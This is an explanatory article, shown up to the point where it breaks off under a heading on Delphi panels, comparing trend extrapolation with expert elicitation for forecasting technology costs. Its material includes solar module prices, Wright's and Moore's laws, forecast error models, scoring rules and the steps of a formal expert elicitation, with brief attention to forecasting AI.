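# Trend extrapolation versus expert judgement in forecasting technology and AI

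## What the two methods are and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what a machine, material or process will cost, how well it will perform, when it will arrive or how fast it will spread. It grew into a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to the military. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* traces its modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report in which a committee of experts advised the US Army Air Forces on future research. Twenty years later Gordon Moore, a future chief executive of Intel, instead looked at how quickly computer chips had been improving and predicted that the improvement would continue.

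Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on both expert judgement (asking people who know the field) and trend extrapolation (extending a line through past data). The two methods can give very different answers. Both have a track record in energy, in other technologies and to some extent in AI, so it is possible to check which has erred less, on what sort of question, and why.

### One solar panel, two forecasts

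The price of a solar module (the panel itself, without installation) makes a convenient first case, because people have forecast it both ways.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) forecasts solar module prices by extending their past trend. It uses 34 years of prices, ending at $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and no information about silicon, factories or subsidies. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The method carries that rate forward and gives a range of likely prices that widens with each year ahead, by more if past price changes were more erratic. For 2030, it gives a central price of about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, and the paper's parameters imply a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.20.

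In the second half of 2016, Lam et al. (2018, *A sunny future*) asked 16 specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories about Chinese solar manufacturing. Each gave a best, a lower and an upper estimate of what a module would cost to make in 2030. For one standard type, the best estimates ranged from $0.16 to $0.46 a watt and averaged $0.27. These experts knew about diamond-wire saws, silver paste and the price of purified silicon, and could give reasons for their estimates.

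The world price was about $0.09 a watt in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Quarterly Solar Industry Update* (2025), which is already below both central figures. The two forecasts are hard to compare because they start from different years, and one is of a price while the other is of a cost. The trend's $0.15 is closer to the 2025 price than the experts' $0.27, but this doesn't yet show that the trend was more accurate.

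*Trend extrapolation* means forecasting by extending a measured past series with a fixed rule. The rule may tie cost to the calendar (the generalised Moore's law, a roughly constant percentage fall each year) or to cumulative production (Wright's law, a constant percentage fall with each doubling). *Expert elicitation* means a structured procedure for getting numerical forecasts, usually with ranges, from people who know a field. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" and warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for doing the science. Its structure separates it from one specialist's hunch, which the National Academies survey calls a "genius forecast". Expert judgement is the wider term, covering hunches, surveys and elicitations.

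Researchers also collect judgements from *superforecasters*, generalists recruited for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions.

Trend extrapolation is free of vested interests, and anyone can test it on old data, but it assumes that whatever drove the past will keep driving the future. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2016), in *The Future Prospects of Energy Technologies*, argue that expert elicitation avoids this assumption, because experts may know of developments that have not yet reached the literature or the price data. Farmer and Lafond reply that experts share information, follow one another and sometimes have a stake in the answer. They cite US nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They still favour using the two methods side by side.

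### Where the two methods run together

The two methods overlap. Lam et al. asked each expert to explain why costs had fallen between 2005 and 2015 before asking about 2030, so that decline probably influenced the answers. Presumably many experts start from some version of the trend and adjust it for what they know.

Trend extrapolation also involves judgement, mostly before any arithmetic starts, such as when the forecaster chooses which period to use. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* summarises an industry roadmap that puts the fall in module prices per doubling of cumulative shipments at 26.0% over 1976–2025 and 40.8% over 2006–2025. Both rates describe the past correctly, but three more doublings from $0.09 would bring the price to 3.6 cents at the first rate and 1.9 cents at the second.

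Forecasters also have to choose which data series to extrapolate. The long price record in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources end to end, and its figures from 2010 onward come from modules sold in Europe. Wright's law gives the cost at a certain level of production, not in a certain year, so putting a date on the forecast requires an assumption about how production will grow, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes for solar modules. Forecasters must choose the model's structure too. *The structure of technological learning*, which deals with equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, finds that different defensible assumptions about how learning spreads between regions and variants give materially different projections, even with the same learning rate.

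Some methods combine the two by design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which experts rate how complex a component is and how much customising it needs, rather than estimating its cost. The rate of cost decline then comes from past data on similar components. This method would be hard to classify as purely extrapolation or purely judgement. A workable rule is to call a method extrapolation if a second person could rerun it on the same data and get the same number, and judgement if not.

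### Measuring the error

An invented example illustrates the scores that matter. A battery and a pump each cost $100 today. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict what each will cost in five years, and a third line in the table repeats today's cost as its forecast. Five years later, the battery costs $50 and the pump $80.

| | Battery (log error) | Pump (log error) | Average size of error | Average with signs |
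|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $60 (+0.18) | $60 (−0.29) | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Ben | $80 (+0.47) | $75 (−0.06) | 0.27 | +0.20 |
| No change | $100 (+0.69) | $100 (+0.22) | 0.46 | +0.46 |

The *log error* is the natural logarithm of the forecast minus that of the outcome. It measures error as a ratio, so forecasts of double and half the true cost count as equally bad (+0.69 and −0.69). In dollars, the first error would be twice as large as the second. Ratios also allow a fair average over things as different as a transistor and a power station. Farmer and Lafond subtract in the opposite order, which changes the sign of each error but not its size.

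*Bias* is the average error, keeping the plus and minus signs. Ana and Ben miss by similar amounts, but Ana's errors nearly cancel, while Ben tends to forecast costs that are too high. For a cost, a positive bias means that the forecaster underestimated progress. For a quantity that rises as technology improves, such as a test score, underestimating progress gives a negative bias.

The bottom row is the *no-change forecast*, the prediction that a quantity will stay where it is. It takes no skill, so a method that cannot beat it adds nothing. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-run trend, and Farmer and Lafond note that the record is consistent with a random walk without drift. For a series like that, the no-change forecast is about as good as any forecast can be.

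Forecasts given as ranges can also be scored by *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that land inside the stated ranges. 90% ranges should contain about 90% of outcomes. Suppose Ana gave $40–$90 for both products, and Ben gave $70–$95 for the battery and $65–$90 for the pump. Ana's ranges contained both outcomes, and Ben's contained one. Two outcomes are weak evidence, but if half of Ben's 90% ranges missed over a hundred forecasts, Ben would be overconfident. Forecasters can score well on coverage alone by giving very wide ranges, since a range from $1 to $1,000 would contain nearly every outcome. Verdolini and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

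A range must also have a stated probability before anyone can score it this way. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from half to double that figure (3 to 12 cents). They state that these are not confidence limits. The range shows the expected size of the error, so an outcome of 13 cents would not by itself have counted against the method.

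Yes-or-no questions need a *probability score*. The usual one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If Ana gave a 70% chance that the battery's price would fall below $60, Ben gave 20%, and the price did fall below $60, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.64. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and a rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21, but claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

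The same arithmetic works on real forecasts. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 experts for the chance that some kind of solar module would sell for $0.30 a watt by 2030. Only seven put the chance above 50%. Modules now sell for far less than that, so each of the other eleven scores 0.25 or worse, no better than someone who answered 50%. This is only one question, though, so a poor score could be bad luck.

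### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing the two solar forecasts for 2030 can mislead, partly because they concern different quantities. Lam et al. asked about production cost rather than price because price also reflects gluts and shortages. Overcapacity caused the 2024 price collapse, and at such times a module can sell for less than it cost to make. Prices also differ by country. Because of tariffs, US buyers were still paying around $0.27 a watt in late 2025, according to the Department of Energy, so a forecast of $0.27 would have been right for the United States but three times the world price.

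2030 has not arrived yet, but Farmer and Lafond's rule gives about $0.25 for 2025, nearly three times the actual world price even before adjusting for inflation. So the trend also greatly underestimated how far the price would fall.

The forecasters also had different information. Farmer and Lafond's data stopped in 2013, while the interviews took place in 2016. The same 10% rule gives about $0.16 in 2030 if it starts from $0.64, the price in early 2016, but $0.10 if it starts from $0.41, the price to which an oversupply had pushed it within a year. That gap is as wide as many of the disagreements between methods. Differences in information can just as easily make a trend forecast look better as worse. Farmer and Lafond's parameters imply roughly a three-in-four chance of a price under $0.30 in 2030, which looks far better than the odds from Curtright and colleagues' panel, but Farmer and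 Lafond had five more years of prices.

The standard way to control what information a forecast uses is a *hindcast*, in which researchers forecast from a past date using only the data up to then and compare the result with what followed. They can test an extrapolation rule this way thousands of times, but not today's experts, who already know what happened. Researchers can therefore score expert forecasts only where someone asked for them and recorded them at the time, which leaves far fewer cases.

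Hindsight can still enter a hindcast through the choice of which series to test. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over their full records. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had been getting more expensive. The filter makes sense for studying technologies that improve, but a forecaster in the past could not have applied it, because it relies on later data. Their error rates therefore describe technologies whose costs did fall over the full record.

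The cleanest design tests both methods on the same technologies and the same outcome year. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) did this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, which compares forecasts made in various past years with the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The six tests are not independent, however. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the research team stresses that the technologies are correlated and that the study covers a particular period. If one wave of climate policy lowered the costs of several technologies together, the six results are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

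### Three kinds of question

Solar prices are easy to forecast in one respect, because they are a continuous quantity with a long history. AI has some quantities of this kind. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Forecasters can apply a trend rule to any of these, although benchmark scores, unlike prices, have a ceiling. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often reach *saturation* within two years of release, meaning that scores crowd near the maximum and no longer separate better systems from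 worse.

Trend extrapolation cannot directly forecast the year of an event that has never happened, such as machines outperforming people at every task, because there is no series of past values to extend. A forecaster can extend training compute instead, but must then judge how much compute the event requires. The no-change forecast becomes "not yet", which stays correct until the event happens, so scoring is slow. Survey estimates also depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can shift them by ten to fifteen years.

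Social effects, such as the number of jobs that AI displaces, depend on capability and on other factors, including what the systems cost to run, what the law allows and whether firms reorganise around them. One large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, gives a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An accurate forecast of the first milestone would leave most of the delay before the second unexplained. Forecasts of social effects are also harder to score, because someone has to work out how much of a change in employment AI caused.

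## How cost-curve extrapolation works and how large its errors are

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation most thoroughly on costs, because long records of unit cost exist for dozens of products, from transistors to beer. The forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster fits to past values. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 extrapolation studies and found that they used S-shaped growth curves, time-series models and, more recently, hybrids with machine learning. Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law are much simpler, and Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, consider them the best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs.

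### Wright's law and Moore's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published an article in 1936 on what determines the cost of airplanes. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the airplanes produced up to a given point. Forecasters now apply the same pattern to the unit cost of many other products, and to whole industries as well as single factories:

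c = a × Q⁻ᵇ

Q is cumulative production (everything made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly the cost c falls. Any doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the fall per doubling, or *learning rate*, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% when production goes from 100 units to 200, and by the same percentage when it goes from one million to two million.

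A technology with a high learning rate can still improve slowly if its cumulative production takes a long time to double. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates learning rates of 23% for solar modules (b = 0.38) and 83% for American milk (b = 2.59). But cumulative milk production grew by only 0.7% a year, so it would take about a century to double. Milk, for which the data track performance instead of cost, improved by about 2% a year, compared with about 12% for solar modules.

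Gordon Moore's rule began with even less data. In 1965 Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The points showed the number of components on the most economical chip between 1959 and 1964. The number had been doubling every 12 months, and extending the line to 1975 gave 65,000 components. The best-known version of Moore's law has a doubling every two years, so the trend did not keep its original slope.

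The generalised Moore's law replaces components with cost and chips with any technology:

c = c₀ × e^(μt)

Here c₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since the start, and μ is the annual change in the natural logarithm of cost. A μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. Time is the only explanatory variable in the rule, which leaves out production, research spending and policy.

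### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Wright's law and Moore's law give nearly the same forecasts in most data, because cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. When it does, Wright's law also implies that cost falls exponentially over time. If production stops, however, Wright's law predicts that cost will stop falling, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling.

Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that Q = Q₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives:

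c = a × Q₀⁻ᵇ × e^(−bgt)

This is Moore's law with μ = −bg, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues later found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined. For solar modules, multiplying b (0.380) by the annual log growth in cumulative production (0.318) gives an annual fall in log price of 0.121, the same as the estimate made directly from prices without production data.

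Fluctuations in annual production do little to help separate the two laws, because Wright's law uses cumulative production, and one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* derives a formula for this smoothing. If production grows by 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about 22% as much as that of annual production. For benzene, an industrial chemical, the standard deviation of the growth rate was 11 percentage points for annual production and about 1 for cumulative production, so plotting its cost against cumulative production is almost the same as plotting it against time.

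### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large statistical comparison of such rules. They collected every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. This gave them 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other areas, with records covering 10 to 39 years.

They compared six candidate laws. Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, they tried Wright's law with a one-year delay and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual output, so that all progress comes from economies of scale. The other two were Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's combination of Wright's law with Goddard's, and the economist William Nordhaus's combination of Wright's with Moore's.

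The team ran hindcasts for each technology, starting from many past years, and recorded the log errors. The Wright's law hindcasts had an advantage because they used the actual production figures for the years being forecast.

Nordhaus's hybrid fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the team dropped it from the final comparison. The model estimates separate effects for time and experience, but the two rise together in the data, so small quirks in the data could change the estimates a lot. Of the remaining five models, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. The hybrid of Wright and Goddard did worse at long horizons, as did Moore's law to a lesser extent.

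These gaps between laws were small. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times larger, so the error depended far more on whether the forecast was for beer (one of the easiest cases) or transistors than on the choice of law.

Errors also grew at an increasing rate as the forecast horizon lengthened, with the square root of the log error rising linearly by about 2.5 percentage points for each additional year ahead. In the team's forecast for electricity from home solar systems, the expected error for 2020 was a factor of two in either direction. For 2030, the central forecast was 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

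### Where the errors come from

Nagy and colleagues measured how forecast errors grew but did not explain why. Farmer and Lafond derived that growth from a model of how costs change, which lets forecasters calculate a range for a new forecast.

Their model works with y, the natural logarithm of cost. Each year y changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n:

y (next year) = y (this year) + μ + n

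The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Statisticians call this model a *random walk with drift*. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar modules this year, next year's forecast starts from that higher price, and nothing in the model pulls the price back to an old trend line. Nagy and colleagues had instead assumed that costs scatter around a fixed line. Solar costs were above the line when their data ended in 2009, so their forecast began with a sharp drop. Prices did then fall steeply, but Farmer and Lafond found that, across many technologies, starting from the latest price gives smaller errors, especially over short horizons.

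The forecaster does not know μ and has to estimate it by averaging the last m annual changes. When these changes are added up, all the prices in between cancel out:

estimated μ = (latest y − y from m years earlier) / m

Only the first and last prices affect the slope, so an unusual year at either end can distort the whole forecast.

To forecast t years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest y and adds t times the estimated μ. The actual outcome will be the latest y, plus t times the true μ, plus t years of new shocks. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast leaves two sources of error:

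error = t × (estimated μ − true μ) − (sum of the next t shocks)

Each shock has variance K², so t independent shocks have a total variance of tK². The average of m past changes misses the true drift with a variance of K²/m, and multiplying that miss by t multiplies its variance by t². Past shocks caused the misjudged slope and future shocks cause the rest, so the two errors are independent and their variances add:

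error variance = K² × A, where A = t + t²/m

The first term, t, comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true slope. The second, t²/m, comes from misjudging the slope. It grows faster because a wrong slope adds error in the same direction every year, whereas shocks partly cancel one another. The two terms are equal when t = m, so a forecast 20 years ahead from 20 years of data gets half its error variance from each source. At longer horizons, the slope error contributes more.

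The formula also shows when the trend should beat a no-change forecast. The same future shocks affect both, but the no-change forecast's additional error is the whole drift, while the trend forecast's is only the error in estimating the drift. On average, the trend has the smaller squared error if the drift is larger than K divided by the square root of m. For primary aluminium, whose cost fell by about 2% a year with a volatility of 8%, meeting this condition takes roughly 15 years of data. With a shorter record, a forecaster would expect to do better by predicting no change.

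### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what a hypothetical technology will cost in ten years. The forecaster has 20 years of past cost changes (m = 20), with an average log change of −0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15.

The central forecast of the log change is 10 × −0.10 = −1, so the median forecast is e⁻¹, or 37%, of today's cost. For the range, A = 10 + 100/20 = 15, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √15, or 0.58. With a normal approximation, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.96 in logarithms, either way. This gives a range of 14% to 96% of today's cost.

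So after 20 years of fairly steady improvement, the forecast for the next ten runs from a sevenfold fall in cost to almost no fall. Other assumptions give these ranges:

| Assumption | Variance multiplier | 90% range, as a share of today's cost |
|---|---|---|
| True slope known | 10 | 17% to 80% |
| 20 past years | 15 | 14% to 96% |
| 20 past years, correlated shocks | 27 | 10% to 132% |
| 5 past years | 30 | 10% to 142% |

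The volatility is also an estimate, which widens the ranges further. Farmer and Lafond account for this by using a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With 20 years of past data, the range becomes 13% to 100%. With five years, the adjustment is much larger, and many measures of AI capability have closer to five years of data than 20.

The third row adds the correction for *autocorrelation*, the tendency of a good year to follow a good year and a bad year to follow a bad one. Part of this comes from how people record the data. Annual figures are usually averages over the year, so a price jump in the autumn appears partly in one year's figure and partly in the next. In the corrected model, each year's shock includes a fraction θ of the previous year's new disturbance. Runs of bad luck then last longer, and the multiplier becomes:

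[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × A] / (1 + θ²)

When θ is zero, this equals A. With θ at 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond chose, the multiplier in the example rises from 15 to 27. The chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than today rises from about 4% to about 10%.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested these formulas on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five annual changes so that they could make 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years. They then divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the formula's predicted growth in error over the forecast horizon. If the model was right, the scaled errors of two-year forecasts for milk and fifteen-year forecasts for transistors should follow the same distribution.

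Squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicted, and the pooled errors fitted the Student distribution. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so the 6,391 results were far from independent. To allow for this, the researchers simulated thousands of datasets with the same structure and checked that the real errors looked like the simulated ones. Without the autocorrelation correction, the model clearly failed, because the real squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted.

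The value of θ is the weakest part of this result. Farmer and Lafond's estimates from the individual cost series averaged about 0.25, a value their test rejected. They got 0.63 by choosing the value that best matched the forecast errors. The model therefore matches the overall size of the errors partly by construction, although fitting a single number could not guarantee a match at all 20 horizons. The gap between the two values may mean that θ is compensating for something the model leaves out, such as *structural breaks* (lasting changes in the rate or form of a trend). Farmer and Lafond see several such breaks in their data, and these contribute to the errors they measure even though the model does not include them.

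Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to predict slightly larger cost declines than occurred, though few series were long enough to test this. Using more history reduced the errors. This held for up to 16 annual changes, and the pattern was much the same with up to 35, although only five technologies had records that long. The improvement suggests that old data remained useful and that the underlying rates of progress were fairly stable.

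Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. Volatility was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the annual rate of improvement, so it would typically be near 0.10 for a technology improving by 10% a year and near 0.40 for one improving by 50% a year. Farmer and Lafond had no theoretical reason to expect this. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), which simulates inventors combining existing ideas into new designs, produces a similar pattern.

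Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules can be tested against later prices. The 2025 world price was far below their central figure but still inside the 95% range that their parameters imply, which runs from roughly $0.05 to $1.25 a watt in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% ranges. These results give the ranges some support, although a price can easily fall within a range whose top is 25 times its bottom.

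### The technologies that are missing

Any database that requires a long run of cost data will have *survivorship bias*. It will contain mostly products that succeeded, because companies do not usually keep making a product for ten years if nobody buys it. A forecaster looking at a young technology does not yet know whether it will succeed. The data also come largely from published experience curves, and researchers are presumably more likely to publish a curve that slopes down. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* acknowledges that its dataset "is likely to have a strong sample bias".

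Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on a few unusual technologies by repeatedly discarding a random half of the technologies in their dataset. The pattern of errors hardly changed, which suggests that a few unusual technologies did not drive the results. The check does not address survivorship bias, because every half contains only technologies that survived.

The results also depend on the mix of products. Roughly three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and most of the chemical data come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those series stop just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the raw material for many of the chemicals. A dataset that continued through the 1970s would probably contain more broken trends.

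The missing cases would not necessarily overturn the error formula, because it depends on volatility, record length and horizon, and works equally well for a technology whose cost has no tendency to fall. Bias is a bigger concern. The forecasts were already slightly too optimistic at long horizons for technologies that did improve, and adding technologies that stalled would probably make this worse. The surviving technologies are a reasonable comparison group for a product with decades of sales, such as the solar module, but a poor one for a technology that has had only five good years.

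### Adding production to the error formula

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* treats Wright's law the same way. In its model, each year's change in log cost is proportional to that year's growth in log cumulative production, plus a shock. A forecaster estimates the constant of proportionality from past data and applies it to future growth in cumulative production.

The error again has two parts, and the shock term is still t. The slope term becomes the square of total future growth in log production, divided by the sum of the squares of past annual growth. If production grows at a constant rate r, this is (tr)²/(mr²) = t²/m, as for Moore's law. If production grows twice as fast in future as it did in the past, the slope term is four times as large, because the forecaster extrapolates the estimated relationship over more doublings. An uneven production history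 reduces the slope term because it makes the effect of experience on cost easier to estimate.

The researchers then compared the two laws on 51 technologies and gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has. This should have been a large advantage if experience drives costs, but Wright's law did only slightly better. Its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

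Wright's and Moore's laws also tended to err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their slopes are both estimated from the same few years of prices, so an unusual period distorts both. Cumulative production rises almost as steadily as time, so using one instead of the other changes the forecast little. After the forecast date, the same unpredictable shocks, such as a shortage of raw materials or a price war, affect the accuracy of both. Agreement between a Wright forecast and a Moore forecast is therefore very weak evidence that either is right, and averaging them doesn't help much because their errors don't cancel.

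### Does producing more make things cheaper?

Costs can fall as production rises without production causing the fall. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe two other explanations. Lower prices may attract more buyers and so raise production. Or something else, such as advances in a neighbouring industry, may reduce costs while production happens to be growing. Adding a time trend to the statistical model usually fails to separate these effects because time and experience rise together too closely.

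Data from the Second World War offer a way to avoid this problem. The US military bought what it needed for the battlefield, largely regardless of price, and production of many items rose steeply and then fell. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling even after output dropped, broadly in line with growth in the total number built.

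Lafond and colleagues assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for government contracts. They estimated that time alone accounted for about a third of the decline in costs in the productivity data, 60% in the unit costs, and 54% in the contract prices. They conclude that experience and a general time trend contributed about equally.

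The result is less solid for contract prices, where the effect of experience disappears if each category of equipment has its own time trend. The researchers also had no product-level data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war. Even so, this is better evidence than an ordinary experience curve, because falling equipment costs did not cause the military to order more.

Other evidence suggests that production plays a smaller role. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* uses a simulation to attribute differences in the rate of progress at least partly to technical structure, such as how strongly a product's components interact, and finds that the amount of effort matters little. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, analysed 4,405 space launches since 1960 and found that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by about 21%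 with each doubling of cumulative payload, but by only about 6% within a single family of rockets. Over the past three decades, the average cost fell more because payload moved to cheaper rockets than because existing rockets improved, and only the latter is learning by doing in the usual sense.

How much of a cost decline is due to production experience matters less for forecasting, as long as production continues on its old path, than for a government deciding whether to subsidise production to bring down costs. If experience explained only half the decline in solar module prices, as it did for wartime equipment, an extra doubling of production would reduce the price by about 12%, not 23%. Nobody has shown that the wartime share applies to solar, and Lafond and colleagues stress that the effect varies a great deal between products.

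### When production leaves its old path

To forecast the cost in a particular year with Wright's law, a forecaster must also forecast production, which can be harder than forecasting the cost. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar power's growth trend continued, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. An International Energy Agency scenario meant to be optimistic about renewables had solar supplying 16% of electricity, which is only part of total energy, in 2050. Using these two paths in the same experience curve would give very different dates for reaching the same cost.

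Terzi and Nicoli tested this problem with a hindcast from 2015. They fitted Wright's law to launch costs up to that year and tried several assumptions about how much payload would go into orbit over the next decade. The most accurate was that payload would keep growing at its 30-year average rate, and actual costs stayed within that forecast's margin of error until 2023. An automatic time-series forecast of payload was the least accurate. Annual payload grew by an average of 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 but has grown by 31% a year since 2020, so Terzi and Nicoli think their method is more likely to underestimate future cost falls than to exaggerate them. The learning rate also changed, with costs falling by 17% per doubling during the Cold War and by 44% afterwards.

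Moore's law requires no production forecast, but it assumes that changes in production don't affect costs. This assumption will soon matter for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their present rates, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible paths for a slower expansion. If time and experience both affect costs, the cost will presumably be somewhere between the two forecasts. The difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either one, and Baumgärtner and Farmer say that the choice between the laws remains open.

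Forecasts of wind power costs depend little on which law is used but heavily on which costs are extrapolated. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, including installation, have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that bigger turbines cost less for the power they provide but are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Extrapolating the two parts separately gives about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35. A single exponential trend through the total cost would eventually fall below that floor.

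## How expert elicitation works and where its errors come from

Extrapolation requires a series of past data, which some technologies barely have. Few power stations capture their carbon dioxide, for example, so there is no long record of what carbon capture costs. Engineers who have worked on the equipment can still estimate the cost, partly from unpublished knowledge.

Experts can also allow for a change of trend. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, give the example of Brazilian ethanol, whose cost began to fall much faster after 1985. A forecast extrapolated from earlier data would have been too pessimistic, although experts might also have missed the change. And experts can answer conditional questions, such as what nuclear power would cost in 2030 if governments spent ten times as much on research. Forecasters can't extrapolate that from past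 prices if spending has never changed by so much.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, think the method suits quantities that people could measure in theory but can't yet in practice. They add, following Morgan, that there may be no experts who can predict outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave.

### A formal elicitation, step by step

To estimate what a new type of nuclear reactor will cost in 2040 by expert elicitation, an agency first chooses experts. The energy elicitations that Verdolini and colleagues list used between three and 163 experts (the latter in a survey on wind power), with an average of 18. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that five to twelve are usually enough for a stable average. With fewer than five, one odd answer can change the result a lot. They recommend choosing people with varied backgrounds,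 because credentials and recommendations from colleagues don't predict who will judge uncertain facts well.

The agency then has to define the quantity. A good definition passes the "clarity test", meaning that everyone could agree on the answer once 2040 arrives. "The cost of nuclear power" fails because it doesn't specify the country or whether fuel and waste storage count. "Construction cost per kilowatt, in 2025 dollars, of reactors completed in the United States in 2040" is much better. The question should also state the conditions experts should assume, such as the research budget. Otherwise, each expert has to imagine the possible budgets and average over them.

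The experts then receive a briefing on the technology and on common mistakes in judging probabilities. The training in an online nuclear study by Harvard researchers included a well-known figure about how badly experts had judged their own uncertainty about the speed of light.

Experts then give percentiles. If an expert's 10th percentile is $3,000, that expert sees a 10% chance that the cost will be lower. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 10th and 90th are the ends of an 80% range. In the Harvard study, experts had to give the two ends before the middle, presumably so that they wouldn't settle on a best guess and add a small margin on either side. They then had to imagine how the true value could fall outside their range, and revise their answers if necessary.

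An interviewer can check an expert's consistency by asking the same question in another form. If an expert gives $3,000 as the 10th percentile for a cost but later puts the chance of a cost below $3,000 at 30%, the expert needs to change one of the answers. Verdolini and colleagues found that only 18% of the energy studies asked for both percentiles and probabilities, because answering both takes experts longer.

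Finally, the agency can report each expert's answer separately, as Morgan recommends, or combine them. Some protocols have the experts discuss the question until they agree on one distribution. Others average the answers, either equally or with more weight for experts who do well on test questions. In Cooke's "classical model", these questions come from the experts' own field, and the analysts already know the answers or will soon learn them. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in North America's Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 such questions. Seven of them did so poorly that they received no weight. Weighting all nine equally gave nearly the same median estimates, but the ranges were on average 34% wider.

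Many of these steps rest on common sense more than on experiments. Hanea and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously measured how much training improves judgements. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that almost every choice of method lacks empirical evidence.

### Delphi panels, surveys and tournaments

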